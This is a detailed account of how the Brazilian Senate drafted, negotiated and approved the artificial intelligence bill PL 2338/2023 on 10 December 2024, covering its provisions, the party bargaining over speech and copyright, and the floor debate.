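# The Brazilian Senate's approval of the artificial intelligence bill (PL 2338/2023) on 10 December 2024

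## The bill and how it reached the Senate floor

On 10 December 2024 the Brazilian Senate approved PL 2338/2023 (PL stands for *projeto de lei*, or bill), which would set general rules for artificial intelligence in Brazil. The Senate did not record how each senator voted. The bill then went to the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house of Congress, which must also approve it before it can become law.

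### From the jurists' draft to the committee's vote

The bill began as a draft by legal experts from outside Congress. In 2022 the president of the Senate, Rodrigo Pacheco, appointed them to a Commission of Jurists to write a single replacement for several AI bills already before the Senate. The commission started work that March under Ricardo Villas Bôas Cueva, a judge of the Superior Court of Justice, and Laura Schertel Mendes, a law professor at the University of Brasília. *The Artificial Intelligence Legislation in Brazil* (Zanatta and Rielli, 2024) gives a detailed but partisan insider's account of what became of the draft. Zanatta and Rielli write for Data Privacy Brasil, an advocacy group that contributed to the jurists' text and campaigned for the bill.

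PL 21/2020, one of the bills already waiting in the Senate, had passed the Chamber, but the jurists set it aside and wrote a new text. An opinion article republished by the news site RedeGN praised their work as technical and well made, but complained that their final report did not explain why they had started over. As a result of their choice, when the Senate later approved its own bill and shelved the Chamber's, the deputies received a text they had not written.

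Pacheco filed the jurists' draft as PL 2338/2023 on 3 May 2023. He is a senator for Minas Gerais, then in the centrist Social Democratic Party, and as president of the Senate he controlled what came to the floor and when. On 15 August 2023, at his request, the Senate created a Temporary Internal Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CTIA) to examine the jurists' draft and the competing bills together. Two days later, according to Senate records, its members elected Carlos Viana as chair and Marcos Pontes as vice-chair. Viana, of the Podemos party, also represents Minas Gerais. Pontes, a former astronaut, had been science minister under President Jair Bolsonaro.

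Viana chose Eduardo Gomes, a senator for Tocantins, as rapporteur. The rapporteur writes the report on a bill and recommends which amendments to accept. Gomes and Pontes both belonged to Bolsonaro's Liberal Party, the main opposition to the government of President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva. An opposition senator was therefore in charge of drafting a bill that the government wanted.

The committee had 120 days to finish, according to the minutes in Senado Federal's *Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial no Brasil* (2023). It took 478, and the Senate extended the deadline repeatedly. The bill's official log, Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023* (2023), lists ten hearings between 17 October and 1 November 2023 and four more in July and September 2024. Witnesses came from the data protection authority, Google, the banking federation, a trade union confederation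 and the music business (the singer Marisa Monte spoke in July). Pontes proposed a complete text of his own in the first amendment.

Gomes published a preliminary version on 24 April 2024. It merged ten bills, including PL 2338, according to Mondaq's *Senate Commission Presents Substitute for Artificial Intelligence Act*. A formal report followed on 7 June, with revisions on 18 June and 4 July. Senators had filed six amendments by the end of April and 145 by 11 July. In the largest change of these months, Gomes replaced the proposed central enforcement authority with a network of existing regulators. Zanatta and Rielli attribute this to businesses' worry about concentrating power in a new state agency.

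The committee was due to vote on 9 July but postponed the vote the same day that Marcos Rogério, another Liberal Party senator, filed requests for a delay. Apart from one hearing in September, the bill then made no progress until late November. The news outlet Brasil de Fato named the National Confederation of Industry, Google and Meta among those resisting it. On 28 November Gomes read out a new version with lighter duties for companies. He removed more passages to win votes during another week of bargaining, and the CTIA approved the text on 5 December. The Senate granted the bill urgency the same day and placed it on the agenda for 10 December.

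### How a bill passes through Congress

Gomes, the rapporteur, recommended a substitute text, which replaces a bill's original wording completely. His substitute became Amendment 199. Unlike some Brazilian committees, the CTIA could not pass the bill on its own authority. Its agenda for June 2024, issued by the Senado Federal, marks the AI bills "não terminativo", meaning that the committee's approval was only a recommendation to the full Senate. An urgency motion waives the usual waiting periods between committee and floor.

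Senators often decide by symbolic vote on the floor. The presiding senator asks those in favour to stay as they are, then announces the result. Nobody counts the votes or lists names, though opponents may ask to have their dissent recorded. Because silence counts as assent, nobody can later tell which senators supported the bill and which were merely indifferent. A senator with enough backing from colleagues can demand a recorded count instead.

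When the Senate adopts a substitute, the original bill lapses, along with every amendment the substitute has not incorporated. A party can try to save a rejected amendment by filing a separate-vote request (*destaque*), which has senators vote on that amendment or passage separately from the main text. The party can also withdraw the request, which makes it useful in bargaining. An adopted substitute then goes through a supplementary round of discussion, and if nobody offers further amendments, the Senate treats it as final without another vote.

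Under article 65 of the constitution, the Chamber of Deputies then reviews the bill. If the Chamber approves the Senate's text unchanged, the bill goes to the president, and if it rejects the text, the bill fails. If the Chamber amends the bill, it returns to the Senate, which decides only on the changes. The president has fifteen working days to sign the bill or veto all or part of it, and Congress can override a veto by an absolute majority in each house.

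A bill on protecting children online, PL 2628/2022, followed most of this route in 2025. It started in the Senate, and the Chamber replaced its text with a substitute. On 27 August, the Senate accepted the substitute with minor wording changes, again by symbolic vote, and sent it for presidential approval, Itabira Online reported. The AI bill could change as much. *Brazil's AI Act*, a commentary by the law firm Barbieri Advogados, lists the risk criteria, liability rules, rights and governance structure as matters the Chamber may substantially amend.

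### What the approved text contains

The revised text that the Senado Federal (2024) attached to the file on 19 December has 80 articles. It regulates uses more than technologies, and imposes heavier duties on uses that pose a greater danger to people's rights. Brasil de Fato's *Senado aprova PL da inteligência artificial* (2024) illustrated this with face recognition, which it described as low-risk for unlocking a phone and high-risk for mass surveillance in public places. The text is stricter than that on surveillance, because it prohibits live remote identification in public spaces, with exceptions.

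**Prohibited uses (art. 13).** The bill bans systems meant to induce people to harm themselves or others, systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities to the same end, and systems that predict from someone's personality or past behaviour whether they will commit a crime. It also bans tools that help to produce child sexual abuse material, abusive social scoring by public authorities, and autonomous weapons. The weapons ban is narrower than it looks, since art. 1 exempts systems developed and used solely for national defence. Police may still use live biometric identification in four situations:

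- criminal investigations, with a judge's authorisation and no other means of getting the evidence;
- searches for victims and missing people, or a serious and imminent threat to life;
- crimes in progress that carry more than two years in prison;
- the recapture of fugitives and the execution of court orders such as arrest warrants.

Article 14 lists twelve high-risk uses, among them student admissions, hiring and dismissal, access to essential services, medical diagnosis, self-driving vehicles, emotion recognition, border control and helping judges establish facts. Article 15 lets regulators add others. Credit scoring had its own entry in the bill as Pacheco filed it, reproduced in English in AGORA's *Brazil Federal Senate Bill of Law No. 2338, of 2023* (2023), but has none in the approved text.

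The approved text also changed how systems are classified. Pacheco's version required every provider to assess its system's risk before release. Under art. 12 of the approved text, a company "may" do so and earns some regulatory credit if it does. The digital-rights campaign Coalizão Direitos na Rede (2025) stresses that this self-assessment is important for companies to know their duties, but it is voluntary for most systems. The Câmara dos Deputados briefing *Projeto de Lei sobre Inteligência Artificial no Brasil* points out that generative AI is an exception.

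Articles 5 to 11 set out the rights of people affected by AI systems. Anyone affected has a right to know that they are dealing with an AI system, to privacy, and to freedom from unlawful discrimination. People affected by a high-risk system can also demand an explanation of a decision, contest it and ask for human review. In the 2023 bill, the right to an explanation covered all AI systems, and providers had fifteen days to answer, extendable once. The approved text limits this right to high-risk systems, protects trade secrets, and requires an answer within "a reasonable period".

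Articles 29 to 33 require developers of general-purpose and generative systems, including the large models behind chatbots, to assess their systems' risks. These include "systemic risk", which art. 4 defines as potential harm with a significant impact on fundamental rights. The definition sets no threshold of size or computing power, so a developer could not tell from the bill alone whether its model qualifies. Where there is systemic risk, the developer must do the following before commercial release: describe the model, document its tests and the risks it could not remove, use only lawfully collected data, publish a summary of the training data and limit energy use. Regulators may simplify or waive these duties.

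The bill's copyright rules (arts. 62 to 66) require developers to publish a summary of the protected works they used. Rights holders can forbid the use of their works (art. 64), and a company that uses them for mining, training or development must pay (art. 65). Non-commercial research by universities, museums, libraries and similar bodies is exempt if they had lawful access to the works and do not compete with the works' normal sale. Art. 65 extends payment to rights holders in countries that give Brazilians equivalent protection, although Zanatta and Rielli describe it as due only to holders living in Brazil. The bill leaves the price to individual or collective negotiation.

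**Enforcement (arts. 45 to 54).** The National Data Protection Authority (ANPD) would coordinate the National System for AI Regulation and Governance (SIA), which would include sector regulators such as the Central Bank and the health agency Anvisa. The system would also have a council for cooperation between regulators and a committee of scientists. Sector regulators would write and enforce rules for their own fields, while the ANPD would issue general rules and cover activities that have no regulator. Art. 45 only authorises the executive to establish the system, probably because the constitution allows only the president to propose bills that create or reorganise federal agencies.

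Penalties under art. 50 range from a warning to a ban on operating the system. Fines can reach R$50 million per violation or, for a company, 2% of its group's turnover in Brazil in the previous year. The R$50 million is worded as a total limit. If this limit also applies to companies, the percentage matters only for groups with a turnover below R$2.5 billion, and the maximum fine would be small for the largest technology firms. Under art. 80, the prohibitions would take effect 180 days after publication but art. 50 only after 730, leaving 550 days in which the prohibitions would apply without these penalties.

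### A worked example: screening job applicants

Art. 14 of the bill lists the "recruitment, screening, filtering or evaluation of candidates" as high-risk. It exempts tools that perform a narrow procedural task or do not influence the decision, so a program that only converted CVs into one format would be exempt. Software that scored applicants for cashier jobs at a supermarket chain and passed only the top fifth to a manager would be high-risk, because its scores would determine who gets an interview.

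The software firm is the developer, and the chain is the applicator (*aplicador*), the bill's term for the party that puts the system to use. Under art. 18, both must test the system, keep records and take measures against discriminatory bias, each for its own part of the work. If the chain later used the same scores for a new purpose, such as choosing which cashiers to dismiss, it would take on a developer's duties too.

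Before the system goes into use, arts. 25 and 26 require an algorithmic impact assessment: a study of the risks and benefits to fundamental rights, the measures that reduce the risks, and how well those measures work. The developer or the applicator, depending on its role, must carry out the study, which needs regular updates for as long as the system operates. Its conclusions are public, apart from trade secrets (art. 28), and the assessment documents go into a national database of high-risk systems (art. 44). Since the software handles personal data, the companies can combine the study with the impact report that data protection law may already require (art. 27).

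A rejected applicant has the right to know that software scored the application, to get a free explanation in plain language, and to ask for a person to review the result. The chain must also have staff who can understand the system and intervene in it, unless the chain can show that supervision is impossible or would take disproportionate effort (art. 8). That exception could matter a lot to a chain that receives a hundred thousand applications a year.

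If the applicant complains, the case would probably go to the ANPD, because no regulator oversees supermarkets' hiring the way the Central Bank oversees banks. The 2% limit would cap the fine at R$20 million for a group with R$1 billion in annual turnover. The applicant could also sue for damages under the Civil Code, and under art. 37 the judge would have to shift the burden of proof to the company if the workings of the system made the claim too hard to prove. The fines and the duties on high-risk systems would start two years after the bill is published as law.

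## The agreement between government and opposition

The government and the opposition bargained over the bill from 28 November to 10 December 2024. The opposition got rid of most of the passages it thought could lead to censorship. The government kept the copyright rules and the SIA, the planned system of regulators, and got its vote before the end of the year.

Marcos Rogério, who had tried to delay the bill in July, negotiated for the Liberal Party. Gomes named him as its negotiator on 10 December, according to the Senado Federal's stenographic record of the session. On the government's side, Gomes thanked the Secretariat of Institutional Relations, the presidential office that deals with Congress, then headed by the minister Alexandre Padilha. Gomes was well placed to mediate because he had been Bolsonaro's leader in Congress for more than three years and was on good terms with Randolfe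 Rodrigues of Lula's Workers' Party, who had taken over the same job for Lula.

### The report of 28 November

The version that Gomes read out on 28 November mostly addressed complaints from business. He told the committee that he had examined 149 amendments by then (Senado Federal, *Notas Taquigráficas*, 2024). The main change was to the preliminary risk assessment, which Gomes turned from a duty into a voluntary good practice when he partly accepted Senator Mara Gabrilli's amendment 146. Mecias de Jesus, of the conservative Republicanos party, had proposed deleting the assessment altogether in his amendment 135, according to a summary published by the Senado Federal.

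He also dropped large scale as a criterion for classifying a system as high-risk. He argued that the criterion could have burdened too many AI systems, because most learn from large volumes of data. Companies would no longer need to appoint an AI officer (*encarregado*). The bill would not apply to private, non-commercial use, or to most research and testing before a product reaches the market.

The new version did not resolve the Liberal Party's main complaints, which were about social networks and information integrity. Viana, the committee's chair, set the vote for 3 December and gave senators until the day before to propose changes. They filed 48 more amendments on 2 and 3 December.

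### Two days of concessions

On 3 December, in a written supplement to his report (*Complementação de Voto*), Gomes agreed to remove internet applications, the category that includes social networks, from the high-risk list. He wrote that the entry was too generic and that the bill must never be used against freedom of expression. Marcos Rogério, Mecias de Jesus and Izalci Lucas, another Liberal Party senator, had all asked for this change.

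But in the same document Gomes refused to compromise on information integrity. The bill let regulators add uses to the high-risk list on grounds that included a risk to information integrity, freedom of expression, the democratic process or political pluralism. Gomes defended this provision by pointing out that the United Nations, Unesco and the G20 had already worked on information integrity. He also rejected Marcos Rogério's amendment 157, under which only a specific law could regulate the circulation of online content where freedom of expression was at stake. The amendment covered the use of AI to moderate or recommend posts.

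The committee postponed its meeting that day. Senado Federal's *Notas Taquigráficas* (2024) for the 5 December meeting shows that Gomes had by then reversed himself on both points. The opposition therefore won some of its largest concessions on speech without any public debate in the committee. Viana later told the Senate that he agreed with the objectors and so had suspended a session to let Gomes remove disputed points about social networks. He was probably referring to the meeting of 3 December.

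The table follows the disputed provisions through the three versions.

| Provision | 28 November | 3 December | 5 December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preliminary assessment | Voluntary | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| Internet applications as high-risk (art. 14, XIII) | In | Out | Out |
| Information integrity as a ground for adding high-risk uses (art. 15, XI) | In | In | Out |
| Duty to identify risks from generative AI, including to information integrity (art. 31) | In | In | Out |
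| Online content left to specific legislation (art. 77) | Absent | Absent | In |
| Information integrity as a principle (art. 2, XV) and a definition (art. 4, XXII) | In | In | In |
| Copyright rules | In | In, revised | In, revised |

Gomes called the deleted part of art. 15 "item X" in the committee and "item XI" on the Senate floor. The approved bill still has an art. 31, but it covers a different subject because the later articles moved up.

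Marcos Rogério told the committee that he had fought over information integrity because he feared a "ministry of truth" in the executive. The bill defined the term through the reliability, accuracy and consistency of information, and he asked who would have the power to judge these. Humberto Costa, a Workers' Party senator, had argued earlier in the meeting that the disagreement was artificial, because the rule applied to companies that produce information with AI, not to people who spread false news. He said that someone who asks a chatbot for an article should get one that is true.

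Marcos Rogério told the committee that the wording he objected to was gone. That was only partly right. The principle and the definition both stayed, as did a mention of information integrity in the article on reporting serious incidents, which he had also tried to remove. A principle can still influence how courts and regulators read the rest of the bill, but the deleted item in art. 15 would have had a more practical effect by giving regulators a reason to put the systems that recommend posts back on the high-risk list.

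Gomes made two smaller concessions to senators who distrusted the regulators. Regulators would have to give fuller reasons when they added a high-risk use, and the SIA would have to study periodically whether the law needed updating. Marcos Rogério had wanted Congress itself to review the law after three years.

The opposition got much less on copyright. Marcos Rogério had proposed removing it from the bill (amendment 151). He told the committee that Brazil already had a special law on copyright and that a second set of rules in an AI law could conflict with it, though he did not dispute that creators deserved protection. He offered instead to help pass a change to the copyright law urgently. Gomes kept the rules and adjusted them, accepting one amendment in full and seven in part. Marcos Rogério did not press the point in the committee, but he expected the Senate to return to it on the floor.

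Randolfe Rodrigues announced that he wanted the full Senate to reconsider amendments 153 and 157, the source of the concessions on speech. The committee nevertheless approved the text by symbolic vote, after what Brasil de Fato described as an agreement between the party groups. Chico Rodrigues, a senator from a party allied with the government, said one reason the government was willing to settle was that Lula's administration needed to deliver the bill.

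### The five-day delay and the floor amendments

Randolfe Rodrigues wanted the full Senate to vote on the same day as the committee. The Senate approved the urgency requests on 5 December but put off the vote until the 10th. Pacheco later said several senators had asked him for time to study the text.

Gomes told the Senate on 10 December that the delay had produced an agreement under which his side would withdraw all its separate-vote requests. He said it could do so because the Chamber of Deputies would improve the bill and the Senate would discuss it again in the first half of 2025. This made the agreement easier for everyone to accept, since senators who gave up a demand could hope to win it later. However, the agreement depended on a timetable for the Chamber that no senator controlled.

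Senators filed 45 amendments for the floor, numbered 200 to 244. According to the Senate's log, 30 of them came from Esperidião Amin of the conservative Progressistas party, who withdrew 14 (202 to 215) on 9 December. Gomes recommended that the Senate reject the remaining 31 amendments, whichever side they came from.

Amin's amendment 201 would have deleted every mention of information integrity, while Costa's amendment 218 would have restored the deleted ground in art. 15 and the old art. 31. Gomes rejected both and left the compromise of 5 December unchanged. He also rejected Costa's amendment 217, which would have put internet applications back on the high-risk list. He repeated that the entry had been too generic and could harm freedom of expression. The Workers' Party did not ask for a separate vote on either of these two Costa amendments. None of the three amendments Costa filed challenged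 the new art. 77, although Randolfe Rodrigues had named it as a target five days earlier.

Six amendments, including one by Carlos Portinho, the Liberal Party's leader in the Senate, would have changed or deleted the copyright rules. Gomes rejected them, saying that the committee had already balanced the interests of the sectors involved and that he did not want undue restrictions on authors' rights. He was going against his own party, and this was the clearest case in which the government's side got what it wanted.

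Costa failed to secure his amendment 216, which would have guaranteed human review of automated decisions to punish or dismiss workers. Gomes said that the bill already offered minimum guarantees and that the executive should develop the policy further. Workers would still have the right to human review that the bill gives everyone affected by a high-risk system, but the amendment would have added an explicit guarantee to the bill's section on work.

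Amin also offered a complete rival text of 16 articles (235), which he said would better balance protection and development. Gomes replied that the committee had sought the same balance while examining 189 amendments, by his count. Accepting a new text at that point would have undone the whole agreement. When Amin proposed deleting the entire chapter on the rights of affected people (230), Gomes similarly answered that the committee had already cut those rights back and reserved most of them for high-risk systems.

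### The three separate-vote requests

Rejected amendments could still reach a vote if a party insisted. Three parties filed separate-vote requests on the day of the session, even though Gomes said there was already an agreement to drop them. The parties may have wanted to keep the option of a vote until they knew what the others would do.

The Liberal Party asked for a vote on Portinho's copyright amendment (229). Portinho asked Gomes whether everyone else would also withdraw their requests, and when Gomes confirmed it, he immediately withdrew the party's. This secured the copyright rules, which Costa had just called fundamental.

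Rogério Carvalho of the Workers' Party wrote Amendment 243, on harm to minors, and senators from other parties signed it, including Damares Alves, a conservative former minister under Bolsonaro. Gomes opposed it, arguing that the bill's prohibitions and high-risk rules already covered the subject. Alves said the signatories had come under heavy pressure that day. She accepted the refusal because PL 2628/2022, a separate bill on protecting children online, was already in the Chamber of Deputies, which could adjust both texts.

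The amendment was sensitive because Carvalho had already proposed in committee that the large-scale distribution of content to children by internet companies be treated as high-risk (189). Gomes had rejected that proposal, and a new vote on children's safety could have reopened the argument about social networks. Alves said the amendment was not meant to restrict any freedom, which suggests that opponents had read it that way. Carvalho withdrew the request when the chair asked him about it.

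Amin's amendment for the Progressistas (239) would have added criteria for deciding which systems are high-risk and reduced the powers of the ANPD, the data protection authority, over activities that have no regulator of their own. Amin thought these powers gave one body too much control. Gomes said nobody would supervise those activities without them.

Amin's request was the last one left, and his position was strong. He had helped persuade others to withdraw theirs, and Portinho credited him for this during the session. Amin used that position to object to the SIA itself.

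### Amin's objection and the change to art. 44

Amin argued that Congress could not create the SIA on its own initiative because the constitution leaves such proposals to the president, citing Article 84, which lists the president's powers. He said he had learned the rule in an earlier debate about whether Congress could set up a cyber-defence agency. If he was right, opponents of the law could later ask the courts to strike down the SIA, even if a large majority had voted for it.

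Gomes had already accepted the point when he presented his opinion. The committee's text established the SIA directly, whereas under the new wording the executive "is authorised to establish" it. This provision is art. 44 according to the chair of the session and the official log, but art. 45 in the revised text of 19 December.

The change met Amin's objection, but an authorisation does not oblige the president to act. On 8 December 2025, Lula sent Congress his own bill to create the system, according to *Indicação nº 121/2025* (2025), a document of the Brazilian lawyers' institute (IAB). This suggests that the government did not want to rely on the Senate's wording alone.

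Amin asked for more than the authorisation. He read out a list of systems that should not count as high-risk:

- those that perform a narrow procedural task;
- those that improve the result of work people already do without AI;
- those that detect patterns in past decisions, or departures from them;
- those that carry out a preparatory task for an assessment;
- those that bring greater benefits, presumably than risks.

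The first four closely follow exemptions in the European Union's AI Act. The committee's text had the ANPD regulate activities that had no regulator. Amin also wanted to change this so that the ANPD would consult and advise other public bodies about them. He presented all this as advice to the government and told Gomes to use as many of the items as he liked. Gomes answered that his staff had noted all the suggestions and would work them into the text, and said, "It is accepted." Amin then dropped his request, though he was still waiting to hear which items Gomes would use.

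Before the vote, Senator Weverton, who was presiding in Pacheco's place, announced only one change, the new wording on the SIA. It is also the only floor change recorded in the log.

The revised text is consistent with Weverton's account. The exemption in art. 14 for narrow procedural tasks matches the first item on Amin's list, but the other four items are missing. The log records no change to art. 14, so the exemption was presumably already in the committee's version. The ANPD also kept its power to regulate activities that have no other regulator. Amin therefore got the authorisation, but not the list that Gomes had said he accepted.

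Amin's list would have exempted preparatory tasks for an assessment from the high-risk rules, so the maker of software that ranks job applicants could have argued that the ranking was such a task. The revised text does not include this exemption.

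## The session of 10 December 2024

Musicians and actors watched the vote on the AI bill from the Senate's gallery of honour. According to the stenographic record, Senado Federal's *179ª Sessão Deliberativa Ordinária* (2024), Randolfe Rodrigues named some of them from the floor, including the singers Paula Fernandes, Marina Sena, Kell Smith and Otto, the actor Paulo Betti and the businesswoman Paula Lavigne. Rodrigues said the copyright articles made the bill one of the most advanced AI initiatives in the world. Lavigne had led a group of artists to a meeting with him and Pacheco to argue for copyright protection, the news site Congresso em Foco reported. Amin later joked that he had told the artists he was the one who talked Portinho out of his copyright amendment.

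The bill was fourth on the agenda, and senators spent much of the afternoon on other business. They approved seven ambassadors and three central bank directors in counted votes. The last count was 53 to 3, so at least 56 of the 81 senators voted shortly before the AI bill came up. Congresso em Foco's live page, *Senado vota regulamentação da inteligência artificial e indicações para o BC* (2024), linked to an article by Marisa Monte supporting the bill.

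Two government allies had already spoken for the bill. Zenaide Maia, a doctor and senator from Pacheco's party, said it would protect against fake news and deepfakes, and gave "control of disinformation" as a reason to approve it. Teresa Leitão of the Workers' Party recalled the attack on Brazil's democratic institutions of 8 January 2023, which she said extremists had organised partly through false news on social media. She doubted that the bill's controls would be enough to prevent another attack. Both speeches made it harder for the bill's defenders to argue later in the session that it did not concern what people post online.

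### Girão's request and the dispute over haste

When Pacheco announced the bill, Eduardo Girão, a senator for Ceará from the right-wing Novo party, asked him to postpone the vote. Girão wanted a special floor debate, if necessary on the following Monday, with the vote on Tuesday 17 December. He said the Senate had held such debates on drugs, gambling and the re-election of officeholders, and that senators outside the CTIA, including himself, had been unable to take part in its work. The bill's log lists a formal request from party leaders for the debate.

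He proposed eleven organisations as speakers:

- six from the digital economy: the associations for data centres (ABDC), software (Abes), information technology (Brasscom) and artificial intelligence (Abria), the Conselho Digital, and the e-commerce chamber Camara-e.net;
- three from business in general: the National Confederation of Industry (CNI), the São Paulo commerce federation Fecomércio-SP, and the Movimento Brasil Competitivo;
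- two from farming: the agribusiness association Abag and CropLife Brasil.

Girão said others could join them, but his list had no artists, trade unions, consumer groups or universities.

Pacheco refused because he considered the discussion "absolutely mature". He said the Commission of Jurists had held 12 public hearings and the CTIA 14, and that any senator could have attended the CTIA's hearings. The Senate had also held a special floor debate on AI on 11 June, and Pacheco had already postponed the vote from the previous week at the request of several senators, including Girão.

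Pacheco's figure of 14 committee hearings is correct, according to the Senate's log. A lawyer for the CNI spoke at the last one, on 4 September. Gomes told the session that every institution Girão had named had been heard at least five times. Another debate with them would mostly have repeated arguments they had already made, and Gomes had since given business much of what it wanted.

However, all the hearings dealt with earlier versions of the bill. The June debate took place four days after Gomes's first formal report, and the last hearing was almost three months before he read out the rewritten text of 28 November. Senators outside the committee had five days, including a weekend, to study the text the CTIA approved on 5 December. They nearly had less, because the bill was on the floor agenda that same day, according to the Senado Federal's record of the session. Gomes told the Senate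 then that the text had been debated for 520 days, according to Congresso em Foco's *Senado deixa votação de projeto que regulamenta inteligência artificial para próxima semana* (2024). That number matches neither the committee's 478 days nor the 582 since Pacheco filed the bill.

Girão also complained, correctly, that nobody had seen the final text. During the debate, Gomes was still promising to include Amin's suggestions, and the Senate added the revised version to the bill's file only on 19 December.

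Eliziane Gama, a senator for Maranhão in Pacheco's party, denied that the bill had been rushed, citing more than 20 hearings and two years in the Senate. Gomes said after the vote that legislation always arrives later than people need it. Neither addressed the fact that there had been only five days to read this particular text. Girão's complaint about the text was reasonable, though the debate he proposed would have been a poor remedy. Another week was a small delay for a bill this old, but it would have pushed the vote close to the end of the legislative year and given the parties time to reopen their agreement.

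### The case for the bill

Gomes presented his opinion on the floor amendments immediately after Pacheco's refusal. He predicted that the bill would return to the Senate in the first half of 2025 and thanked both sides for their agreement. He said the bill was "not of the left, not of the right, it is of humanity", a line Congresso em Foco quoted in its report that day.

Gomes spent most of his closing remarks on copyright. He said that people associate it with artists, but that lawyers, doctors and academics also earn their living from what they create and should have a right over its use. He ended by greeting musicians from his state, Tocantins, and people in the hall applauded.

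Humberto Costa spoke next for the Workers' Party and called the bill advanced "within the conditions" of the country. He regretted that it did not guarantee human review when companies hire or dismiss people and did not treat social networks as high-risk. He supported it mainly because of copyright. He argued that AI companies should pay for human creativity, the main input of AI, just as every business pays for its inputs. He then asked whether the rules would not also protect gospel singers, *sertanejo* (country) musicians and writers of books for particular audiences, groups to which he said several of his colleagues had close ties. He was probably addressing conservatives, since gospel and *sertanejo* are popular with their voters.

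Rogério Carvalho, also of the Workers' Party, compared the bill to embroidery, a term he said people in his state, Sergipe, use for complicated work. He argued that no law in a new field is complete from the outset and called this one an honest start. Costa and Carlos Viana, the CTIA's chair, also said the Senate would have to return to the subject.

### Girão's objections and Viana's reply

Amin, who had an agreement with Gomes, joked that the SIA reminded him of George Orwell's Big Brother as a newborn, "naked, toothless" and atheist. Girão was the only senator to speak at length against the bill before the vote. He accepted that Brazil needed rules for AI but said specialists had told him the bill's rules would be among the most backward in the world.

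Girão thought the definition of high risk was so vague that the government could use it to intervene in online content, which he called disguised censorship. He cited a poll, without naming it, in which 61% of Brazilians were afraid to speak on social media. He also feared that the executive could make rules without the approval of Congress. The bill supports the second fear more than the first, because regulators can extend the high-risk list, but no longer on grounds of information integrity.

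Girão said the bill would prohibit the mining of public data and require companies to identify their training material in detail. This overstates the copyright rules, which require only a summary and do not ban data mining itself. But his objection had some merit if "public data" meant anything openly available online, because copyright covers much of it and rights holders could refuse its use or charge for it. He also argued that data mining had contributed to new medicines. The bill's research exemption would protect a university's non-commercial work of this kind, but not a drug company's.

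He warned that a "bureaucratic labyrinth" would hurt start-ups and drive investment to countries with friendlier laws. He gave no estimate of the cost and named no company that planned to leave. The argument is plausible for high-risk systems but weaker for the many systems on which the bill places few duties.

Viana spoke directly after Girão and answered him on censorship. He said there was "not a line" in the bill that put free expression at risk, and that as a journalist he would never have accepted one. In his view the bill regulated the makers of AI tools and left people free to publish their opinions. It would let Brazilian authorities and scientists find out how a system reached its results.

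Viana then said that AI systems can automatically remove content that encourages a teenager to commit suicide, and asked why the law should not oblige their makers to do it. The example weakened his argument because such a rule, though most people would probably want it, would regulate content. Art. 13 bans systems meant to induce people to harm themselves, which is different from removing other people's posts. Art. 77 leaves online content to specific legislation, so the duty he described would probably need another law.

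Viana was also disappointed. He wanted Brazil to use its clean energy to attract data centres, but Gomes had rejected his amendment to encourage them.

### Did the bill guarantee human review at work?

Gama was the last senator to speak before the vote. She praised the bill for requiring human review whenever technology affected a worker's rights. Earlier in the debate, Costa had regretted the absence of such a guarantee, and Leitão had asked the Senate not to leave it out.

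Costa was right that the section on work lacked a rule. Senado Federal's *Emenda (ao PL 2338/2023)* contains one version of it, a new item in art. 58 with the same aim as Costa's rejected amendment 216. The *Emenda* argues that algorithms can repeat the prejudices in their data and cites Amazon, which abandoned an AI recruitment tool in 2018 because it was biased against women.

Gama was partly right, because the general right to human review of high-risk systems covers hiring and dismissal. But a worker would have to know about the right and use it, whereas Gama said review would always happen.

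The amendment might have changed less than either senator implied. Gomes described the section on work as guidance for public policy, so even a guarantee placed there might not have given a dismissed worker a new claim against an employer. *Nota Legislativa PL 2338 2023*, a briefing by the São Paulo engineers' union (SEESP) on an earlier version, had similarly criticised the whole bill, saying it sought to strengthen workers' right to human review but was still far from fully guaranteeing labour rights.

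### The vote

Pacheco left the chair during Girão's speech, and Weverton, the Senate's second secretary and a senator for Maranhão from the Democratic Labour Party, presided over the vote on Pacheco's bill. After the parties withdrew their last separate-vote requests, Weverton announced that the vote would be symbolic. He let Gama speak and then closed the discussion, telling the senators still waiting that they could speak afterwards.

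Weverton read out the new wording on the SIA and put Amendment 199, the substitute text, to the vote. He named Cleitinho, Girão and Hamilton Mourão as voting against it, then declared it approved.

The supplementary round followed immediately. Nobody spoke or offered an amendment, so the Senate adopted the substitute definitively without a second vote. Weverton sent the bill to the Chamber of Deputies. He also archived seven related bills that the Senate had been considering with it, including the Chamber's own PL 21/2020, and the hall applauded.

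Magno Malta, a Liberal Party senator for Espírito Santo, added the fourth dissent after the vote. He interrupted the speeches to ask Pacheco, who was by then back in the chair, to record his opposition. Malta thought the bill had merit but feared the SIA because he believed Brazil's existing agencies failed to supervise their own fields. Pacheco agreed, and the official log lists all four names.

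| Senator | Party and state | Reason given in the debate |
|---|---|---|
| Cleitinho | Republicanos, Minas Gerais | None |
| Eduardo Girão | Novo, Ceará | Haste, censorship, limits on data mining, loss of investment |
| Hamilton Mourão | Republicanos, Rio Grande do Sul | None |
| Magno Malta | Liberal Party, Espírito Santo | Distrust of the SIA |

All four came from the right, and Mourão had been Bolsonaro's vice-president, but most senators on the right did not join them. Bolsonaro's son Flávio, who led the opposition in the Senate, had taken part in votes earlier that day but did not ask to have any dissent recorded. This does not prove that he supported the bill, or even that he was in the room when Weverton put it to the vote, though a senator could go on record against it just by saying so, as Malta did.

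### What senators said after the vote

Gomes spoke first. He recalled his years as Bolsonaro's leader in Congress and thanked Flávio Bolsonaro and the Liberal Party's negotiators. He also thanked several of Lula's ministers, including Fernando Haddad (finance) and Ricardo Lewandowski (justice), and Bruno Bioni, a director of Data Privacy Brasil, whom he had earlier named among the experts who helped with his report. The advocacy group thus influenced the text before the Senate as well as the jurists' draft.

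Gomes said the deputies were now responsible for improving the bill, and mentioned Eduardo Bismarck and "our deputy Canziani" as two who had worked on the subject. He said the work of persuading the three colleagues, "or four", who disagreed would begin the next day, and he hoped to win them over before the bill returned to the Senate. Malta had not yet announced his opposition, but Gomes may have known it was coming.

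Pacheco said little about the content of the bill. He thanked Gomes, Viana, Pontes, the jurists and the senators who had approved it, and apologised for a mistake in the order of speakers. In year-end remarks published in O Mundo Diplomático (*Pacheco faz balanço positivo e aponta desafios para 2025*, 2024), he listed the bill among the Senate's achievements and noted that it still had to go to the Chamber.

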